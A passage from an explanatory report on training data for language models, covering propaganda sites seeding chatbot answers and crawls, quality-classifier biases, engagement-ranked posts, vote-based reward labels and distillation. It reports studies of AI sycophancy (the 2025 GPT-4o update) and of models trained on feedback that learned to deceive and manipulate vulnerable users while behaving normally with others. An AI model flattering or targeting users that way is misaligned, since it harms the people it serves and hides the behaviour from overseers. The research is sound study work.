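GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (late 2026) tested two models on topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers, although many of these answers included a warning or named the source. This supports the idea that such gaps in coverage (data voids) matter, but the study covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general and reports no rate for ordinary questions.

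Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a lack of better pages can't be the main explanation. The researchers mostly blame how the assistants select sources in each language.

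These studies measure what chatbots retrieve or repeat, which is different from what enters their training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined training data in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Common Crawl's archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap made the pages easy to find, and DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to give the site higher priority. Links from other sites could also have contributed to the increase, but neither this report nor DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), which found links to Pravda in Wikipedia's sources, tested whether they did.

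Forty thousand pages is few compared with the roughly two billion in each monthly crawl, though it could matter on topics with little other coverage. DFRLab couldn't check whether any model had learned from them, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data from before 2024. Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. Common Crawl had archived an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT at least 17 times in 2023, and Llama completed it almost word for word from its opening sentence. But DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce anything from another pro-Russian site, Reliable Russian News, though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

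## What do quality classifiers count as good text?

Suppose the beekeeping club's guide passes all four gates. It still has to get past a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages so that a dataset builder can keep only the top fraction. The developers of GPT-3, Llama and PaLM all used one, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) note in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The usual method has five steps:

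1. Choose a reference set, a small collection of documents to treat as good.
2. Turn each document into an embedding, as CLIP does with captions.
3. Train a classifier to tell the reference documents from ordinary web pages.
4. Score every page in the crawl by how probable it is, according to the classifier, that the page came from the reference set.
5. Keep the pages with the highest scores, for example the top 10%.

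The builder of a quality classifier uses a set of reference documents as positive examples and draws the negative examples at random from the crawl. Nobody marks individual web pages as good or bad, so the negatives include good pages too. The classifier can only learn what distinguishes the reference documents from the rest of the web, whether or not that relates to quality.

### Votes and model judgments in the reference sets

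GPT-3's reference set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of web pages chosen by Reddit votes. For the first Llama, Meta used pages cited in Wikipedia articles as its reference set, according to *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024).

In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried a different kind of reference set. They combined high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers. They trained the classifier on about 200,000 of these documents and 200,000 ordinary web pages, and kept the 10% of the crawl that it scored highest.

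FineWeb-Edu, a dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, relies on a model's ratings instead of a ready-made reference set. Its developers asked Llama 3 70B to rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. Builders typically keep pages that score at least 3. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the rating instructions. The top marks are for material suited to grade-school pupils, so a clear text can lose points because its subject is advanced.

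| Classifier | Examples of good text | Rests on votes? | Rests on an earlier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | Partly | No |
| First Llama | Pages cited by Wikipedia | No | No |
| DCLM | Explain Like I'm Five posts, OpenHermes 2.5 | Partly | Partly |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that Llama 3 rated as educational | No | Yes |

These choices lead to very different selections. When *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier and one based on DCLM's to the same crawl, the two classifiers' top 1,000 web domains had only 368 in common.

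### Why the score is a ratio

A page's score depends on how common its features are in the reference set and on the web. Let p_ref(x) be the share of reference documents with features x, and p_web(x) the share of web pages with those features. If the builder trains on equal numbers of both, the share of training documents with features x that come from the reference set is:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

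An ideal classifier outputs exactly this share. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives:

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

The score rises whenever r(x) rises, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r(x), which is called the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose there are only three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
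|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved exercises | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 30% | 8% | 3.75 | 0.79 |
| Casual explanations | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Casual explanations make up half of the reference set but get the lowest score, because they make up an even larger share of the web. Keeping the top 10% of web pages yields 20% solved exercises and 80% encyclopedia-style articles, while keeping the top 2% yields only solved exercises. A stricter cut-off can therefore make the data less like the reference set.

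The general formula shows the same thing. Above the cut-off, the kept data have the distribution p_web(x)/Z, where Z is the share of the web that passes. Since p_web(x) equals p_ref(x)/r(x), this can also be written as:

p_kept(x) = p_ref(x) / (Z · r(x)) if r(x) is above the cut-off, and 0 otherwise

The classifier therefore filters the reference set as well as the web, leaving out any reference text that looks too much like ordinary web text.

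### Better test scores, worse match

Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect in trained models. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a large collection of web text, using five reference sets and a range of cut-offs, then trained language models with 350 million parameters on the text that remained. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science questions, except with a reference set of mathematical pages, where accuracy dropped once the cut-off passed a certain point.

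They also measured how well each model predicted the text of the reference set. With four of the five reference sets, stricter filtering improved these predictions at first and then made them worse, although they should have kept improving if filtering brought the training data closer to the reference set. With two of those four, strict filtering could produce a model that predicted the reference text less well than one trained on unfiltered data. With the fifth, ARC-Easy itself, the predictions and the test accuracy improved together.

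To find out why, they divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also more similar to ARC-Easy than the bottom tenth was, which would explain how test accuracy could improve while the match to the whole reference set got worse.

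Selecting web pages that match the reference set more closely doesn't always produce a better model. Nait Saada and colleagues compared classifier filtering with importance sampling, which selects pages so that the whole selection has roughly the same mix of text as the reference set. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers, the model trained on importance-sampled pages predicted the reference text better than the one trained on classifier-filtered pages, but its test accuracy was lower.

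They also tested whether filtering could beat training on the reference set directly. They built a very large reference set from the top 20% of web pages, then trained a new classifier on it. A model trained on the new classifier's top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set. But that reference set was also filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages are better than text that people have carefully written or checked.

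The researchers conclude that these classifiers are mainly useful for removing bad pages, and they doubt that the scores measure general quality. When they scrambled the words in some documents, models trained on less scrambled data mostly did better even on the more scrambled data. But training on higher-scoring pages often didn't improve results on lower-scoring ones.

### Length and style

A classifier can pick up any feature that separates the reference set from the web. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them scored short pages higher. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when the web pages used as negative examples were also short.

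Style has a similar effect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

One of the pages, a review of a chocolate and rose tea, went from a score of 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite added a heading and replaced "I" with "the user". A lesson on binary code that already scored 4.17 hardly changed.

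With a cut-off of 3, several percent of pages passed the classifiers only after being rewritten. For FineWeb-Edu, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report about 7% in their abstract but 6% in the main text. The main text gives 5% and just over 7% for the two Nvidia classifiers.

Some of the higher scores may be deserved, because FineWeb-Edu's instructions call for higher scores for coherent, well-organized writing, and a tidier page may be more useful for teaching. The experiment also had no rewrites in other styles for comparison, so the higher scores could come from the polish of language-model writing in general.

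The classifier may have learned some of its errors from the model that labeled its training data. Master's students rated 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students per document, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. But the researchers picked documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

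### Whose writing gets low scores

The most detailed audits of whose writing scores well cover older classifiers. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher.

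Each of these effects was modest. With the other factors held equal, the average score (out of 100) rose by about one point for every 14-point increase in the percentage of people living in urban areas, every 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a degree, or every doubling of home values. If one school's area were 28 points higher on the first measure and 34 points higher on the second, with homes worth four times as much, its average score would be about six points higher. Together, all the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the schools weren't a representative sample, because they all used the same website template.

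Topic had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points.

The scores also didn't match other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. For essays from an English-language exam, the exam question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

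Lucy and colleagues studied 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. They tested several classifiers by keeping the top 10% of pages or dropping the bottom 10%. With a classifier based on Reddit links, 43% of game developers' pages made the top 10%, while 31% of home inspectors' pages fell in the bottom 10%. A classifier based on Wikipedia gave high scores to sopranos' and composers' pages and low scores to wedding planners' pages.

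Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. Organizations' pages scored lower than individuals' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organizations can afford editors, but many organizations' pages were short and repetitive or mainly listed products.

Language filters added a geographic bias. Although all the pages had already passed one English check, another common language detector removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detector misclassified as foreign text.

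Neither audit covers DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared FineWeb-Edu scores across 26 subject areas and found science scored among the highest, but they didn't look at who wrote the pages.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines English sentences flagged by at least one of four filters for toxic or sexual text. A widely used list of sexual words accounted for many of the flags. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. A list of slurs flagged the second group slightly more often. Two students reviewed a sample and would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

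Reference sets can also affect which pages get selected in other languages. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on DCLM's English reference set and used it to select French, German and Chinese pages. Models trained on these pages scored 2–4% higher. But in another experiment, educational English text translated into Chinese was less useful for a Chinese exam than text from Chinese sources. The researchers suggest that the English text covered fewer of the exam's topics. An English reference set might also cause a classifier to undervalue the missing topics, but the researchers didn't measure which topics the classifier dropped.

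### The case for filtering

Quality classifiers improve test scores. Li and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on the same web text, filtered in different ways, and averaged each model's results on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained without a quality filter scored 27.5, and the one trained on text filtered by DCLM's classifier scored 30.2. Keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, which fits the poor results of link-based crawling.

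The choice of reference set matters too. The next table compares larger models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on the top 10% of pages as ranked using a different reference set. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Reference set | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 | 29.2% |
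| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2, similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

With much more training, a DCLM model of this size scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher, at 66.2%, but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training text.

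### Reference sets that look like the tests

Part of the improvement may come from the reference sets resembling the tests. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 test questions with their answers among almost 100,000 web pages and scored everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put all the hidden questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high. The researchers' own classifier, trained to recognize accurate, clear and well-written text, didn't noticeably favor them.

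They think the format is the cause. OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five contain many short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning, much like the tests. FineWeb-Edu's instructions specify school material.

Filtering with a quality classifier can make leaked test questions more common in the training data. If the classifier ranks text containing a test question in the top 5%, keeping only that 5% makes the question about 20 times as frequent. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of about 1% of MMLU's questions in the training data for OLMo 1, an open language model, and 24% in the data for OLMo 2. OLMo 2's developers used DCLM's classifier, but the datasets differed in other ways too, so the classifier may not explain the whole increase. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's entries in DCLM's own dataset.

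Leaks don't seem to explain DCLM's good results. When Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions and answers they could find in the training data and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Their search could have missed reworded questions, but if exact copies had caused much of the gain, the score should have fallen.

Even without leaks, a classifier can select pages that give a model practice at the kinds of questions in the test. This practice may be useful, since people often ask chatbots questions, but it makes the test a poor measure of general text quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that no reference set was best on every test and that each favored text resembling particular tests.

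Some reference sets include questions from the tests used to evaluate the language models. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on examples that included translated MMLU questions and questions from INCLUDE, another multilingual exam. They then tested their language models on versions of both. In French, keeping the top 15% of pages raised the average score on eight tests from 39.5% to 42.1%. The score on INCLUDE rose from 38.7% to 47.3%, the largest gain of the eight. The INCLUDE score also rose the most in Spanish but hardly changed in Chinese, so having a test in the reference set doesn't always lead to a large gain.

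Turki and colleagues also used a classifier they had trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic to select French pages. A model trained on those pages averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for one trained on pages selected by a French classifier. This is effectively a tie, because changing the random sample used to train a classifier could shift French results by 0.8 points. The similar scores suggest that the classifiers rely on features that many languages share. The researchers say these could be signs of real quality, Wikipedia's formatting or the standard layout of instructions and answers.

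Godey and colleagues trained their models on text selected for general writing quality. A language model used as a judge generally preferred these models' writing to that of comparable models, but they scored lower on tests. The choice of filter may not be the reason, because in an early trial, small models trained on the top 10% of pages by the researchers' own classifier did about as well on five tests as those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The researchers list other possible causes, such as their software choices and too little exam-style material late in training, but doubt that these played a major role.

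## What do models learn from posts and answers that won engagement?

DCLM's classifier learned partly from Reddit posts with many votes, and GPT-2's training text came from links with at least three votes. Model builders also use likes, replies and thumbs-up clicks as labels.

Like clicks, these counts depend partly on what the ranking showed people. Suppose a feed shows one post to 100,000 people and 1% like it, and shows another to 5,000 people and 10% like it. The first post gets 1,000 likes and the second gets 500, although people who saw the second were ten times as likely to like it.

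### What an engagement ranking selects

Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reported that one file in that code, taken at face value, made a retweet worth two likes and a reply worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes.

Suppose 10% of readers would like post A and 0.1% would reply to it, while 2% would like post B and 1% would reply. If a reply counts 54 times as much as a like, and we ignore other kinds of engagement, A scores 0.10 + 54 × 0.001 = 0.154 and B scores 0.02 + 54 × 0.01 = 0.56. The feed ranks B first, even if most of the replies are complaints.

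In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured what this kind of ranking added to real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

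The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
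| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed's selection. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so the feed that increased time spent was not the one whose political tweets users preferred.

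Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each reader's roughly 20 tweets by whether the reader wanted to see more like them. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility toward the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. A dataset that used these stated preferences as labels would have a political bias of its own.

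The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

In a later experiment, researchers used a browser extension to remove or promote hostile political posts in people's feeds. The Decoder reported that people whose feeds had these posts removed spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, though the effect was small. This supports the idea that a ranker can raise engagement by showing more hostility.

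### X's ranking since the audit

The feed that Milli and colleagues audited no longer exists in that form. In the documentation for its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes a model based on Grok, a language model from xAI, that predicts 15 possible reactions to each post. They include likes, replies and time spent looking, but also blocks, mutes and reports, which have negative weights:

score = Σ weight × P(reaction)

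X says it has removed every hand-written feature, so the model learns what is relevant from each user's past reactions. Outsiders therefore have fewer explicit rules to read. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann calls the newer code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions of the code openly favored posts by Elon Musk, X's owner.

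X keeps changing its weights and signals. In July 2026, it began favoring replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In October, Musk announced that new models would better predict how long people look at a post and whether they finish it, but X didn't explain how much these predictions would count (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*).

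Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* is an unofficial reading of the code, made with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It reports that between August and late 2026, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click rose from 43.2 to 55.72 points, equivalent to 78.7 likes. If this is right, a post with 1,000 likes from August and one with 1,000 likes from December went through noticeably different rankers.

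The new system still seems to favor divisive posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's ranked feed with the chronological feed for the same users and found more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts in the ranked one. The increase in right-leaning posts was similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users, which suggests the ranker wasn't just matching each user's politics.

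Some engagement also expresses disapproval. Research reported by 404 Media found that users, especially Democrats, replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and that X's ranker showed them more such posts as a result. A dataset builder who counts replies would label these posts as successes.

The ranker can also change its audience over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. According to Nature Asia, those who got the ranked feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on whom they followed. As *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains, users kept following the accounts they had started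 to follow. Their later likes therefore partly reflect the old ranking, even in a chronological feed.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens to language models that train on popular posts. They started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and made two datasets:

- **Popular and short:** fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. About 3% of the tweets were this popular.
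- **Unpopular and long:** more than 100 tokens and no reactions at all.

Each dataset held about 1.22 million tokens. The researchers took four chat models that had finished their normal training and trained copies of each on one dataset or a mixture. They then trained every copy on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions.

The largest effects were on Llama 3 8B. On ARC-Challenge, a harder version of the ARC-Easy science test, the copy trained on unpopular long tweets scored 72.1% when told to reason step by step, compared with 57.2% for the copy trained on popular short tweets. Mixtures scored 71.2% with 20% popular tweets, 69.3% with 50% and 64.1% with 80%.

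The next table shows this comparison for all four models. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests. Its risk score goes up to 100, and a higher score means the model complied more. The last column comes from a personality questionnaire in which the model chooses between actions in everyday situations.

| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy score |
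|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

All four models got worse on every measure. The well-known 15-point drop in reasoning was the largest of the four, and the other three models lost 4 to 7 points.

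The damage was hard to undo. The researchers trained the damaged Llama model on ten times as many instruction examples, and it still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with reasoning. Many of its wrong answers contained no reasoning, which makes sense for a model trained on over a million tokens of very short posts.

The personality results are much weaker evidence. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before any of this training. Training on the unpopular tweets alone raised it to 39.7, and training on an even mixture of the two datasets raised it only to 29.4. Qwen3's score fell from 21.5 to about 2 or less after training on either dataset. These scores seem to shift a lot with any further training, so popularity can't account for all of Llama's rise to 75.7.

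### Popularity, length or just tweets?

The two datasets differ in both popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues also selected tweets by one criterion at a time. The table shows how Llama's score changed from the control tweets to the "junk" tweets.

| Test | Selected by length | Selected by popularity | Selected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge with reasoning | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
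| RULER | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| AdvBench risk | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

Popularity affected reasoning more than length did, while length had a greater effect on handling long texts and a much greater effect on safety. The popularity comparison didn't hold length fixed, but popularity and length were only weakly related in these tweets, so length probably doesn't explain the whole drop in reasoning. Oddly, choosing tweets by popularity alone harmed reasoning more than choosing them by both popularity and length. This comparison used one model, with no repeated runs reported, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

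The current version of the paper adds two comparisons. One copy of Llama was trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, and another on random tweets. Both had the same amount of data and the same later training as the other copies.

| Llama 3 8B after training on | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Unpopular long tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
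| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular short tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on random tweets did most of the same damage on two of the tests. Compared with training on unpopular long tweets, training on popular short ones lowered the RULER score by 18.7 points, and training on random ones lowered it by 13.3. The AdvBench risk score rose by 20.8 points with popular short tweets and by 15.1 with random ones. Choosing popular short tweets over random ones therefore lowered the RULER score by about 5 points and raised the AdvBench risk score by about 6. The choice had a larger effect on reasoning, at 9.6 points.

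The size of the effect also depends on how strongly the training changes the model. When the researchers made each training step ten times smaller, the gap on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. They also point out that tweets are only a small part of the huge mixture used in a model's original training, so the experiment applies best to later updates on social media text.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the feed's ranking. A tweet can pass 500 reactions because the ranker showed it widely, because a celebrity wrote it, or because readers liked it. The popular short tweets scored higher on average for negative sentiment (0.175, compared with 0.058 for the control tweets) and were angrier, which fits the audit's finding that Twitter's ranker favored anger. But people might also have shared angry tweets more in a chronological feed. A better test would take tweets that the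 same number of people saw and train one model on those with many reactions and another on those with few.

### Votes as preference labels

Forum votes are a cheap source of the paired answers used to train reward models. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and law. Both comments in a pair reply to the same question or request, and the one with the higher score counts as the preferred answer.

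Early comments have more time to collect votes, so the dataset uses pairs in which the comment written later has the higher score. A head start can't explain that lead, but other advantages remain. If a late comment happens to get a few quick votes and Reddit moves it up the page, more people will see it and vote for it. The dataset's documentation also warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

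Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic used votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number

An answer got an extra point if the asker had accepted it, and answers with a negative vote count got −1. The logarithm keeps very popular answers from dominating. For example, 7 upvotes give a score of 3, and 63 upvotes give only 6. This reduces the effect of visibility but doesn't remove it, because an answer that twice as many people saw will still tend to score higher.

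Hugging Face later used the same scoring in StackLLaMA, a 2023 demonstration of how to train a chatbot on votes. Its reward model picked the higher-scoring answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors may come from votes that reflected timing or an author's reputation, which can't be inferred from the answer's text.

### One planted upvote

Votes also influence later votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) showed this in *Social Influence Bias* with a five-month randomized experiment on a news-sharing site where users could vote comments up or down. They randomly chose 4,049 of 101,281 comments to receive one fake upvote as soon as they appeared and 1,942 to receive one fake downvote. They left the rest alone.

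The first person to see a comment with the fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. These comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Since the comments were chosen at random, they were no better on average than the others. The fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other users responded with extra upvotes.

So luck can affect a vote label, mostly by raising it. Suppose two equally good answers on Stack Exchange would each get 4 upvotes, but an early vote raises one answer's total by 25%, to 5. Under the formula, the answer with 4 upvotes gets log₂(1 + 4) ≈ 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the answer with 5 gets log₂(1 + 5) ≈ 2.6, which rounds to 3. The reward model then trains on a preference for the second answer that exists only because of the early vote.

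This herding may average out if early votes are random, as they were in the experiment. In practice, early votes probably go more often to well-known authors, confident answers and whatever the site displays first. A model can learn some of these patterns, such as a confident tone, from the text.

### Thumbs-up and GPT-4o

ChatGPT users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They can't see how others voted, and usually no ranked list decides which answer they see. If these ratings still make a model worse, the cause isn't users copying each other's votes or an answer's position in a list.

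On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and validated users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It considered this signal useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

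Before the release, offline evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Like the thumbs-up signal, the trial relied on users' immediate reactions, so it could miss the same problems.

This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own failure, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolates the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. The ratings also passed through OpenAI's reward system, and reward models can have their own biases.

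### Experiments on training for approval

Controlled studies make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them. They behaved normally with everyone else, so a check of average answers would easily miss the manipulation.

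In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, showed them to a simulated audience, and trained the models on the versions the audience preferred. The table shows the relative changes they reported after training.

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
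| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The training partly overrode the models' instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so disinformation can still be rare after a rise of 188.6% if it was rare to begin with. Language models simulated the audiences in both studies, and real readers may be harder or easier to fool.

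Neither experiment used a feed to select which posts people saw. A model can therefore learn to flatter or mislead from approval alone, so removing the ranker's influence from engagement data would solve only part of the problem.

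## What passes from an earlier model to the models it teaches or grades?

Language models also take the place of people in ordinary training. An earlier model can write a new model's training examples or grade its answers, which developers call AI feedback. The earlier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also be the starting point for a reward model, which then grades answers starting from whatever the earlier model had learned.

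One chatbot can depend on earlier models in three ways. Suppose a bank has a large model write 20,000 sample conversations and a second model pick the better of two answers in 50,000 cases. The bank then trains a reward model on those choices, starting from Meta's Llama. It chose all three models for their accuracy and price, but each may also pass on tendencies that nobody at the bank wanted or noticed.

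### Opinions in the written examples

A teacher's opinions can appear in the text it writes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on two popular datasets, WildChat (people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (AI-written instructions and answers). They then asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's "values" as its average share of each stance.

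On related subjects, 72.3% of WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca examples were supportive. Training on each dataset shifted models' answers in the same direction. On immigration, a small Llama model gave neutral answers 38 percentage points more often after training on WildChat, and supportive answers 15 points more often after training on Alpaca. Most of the WildChat shift happened in the first tenth of training. The researchers think this shift reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral, refusal-style answers. But the two datasets also contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher model's effect.

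### Traits hidden in number sequences

A builder can look for opinions by reading the examples, but some traits pass through data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed this with an experiment in five steps:

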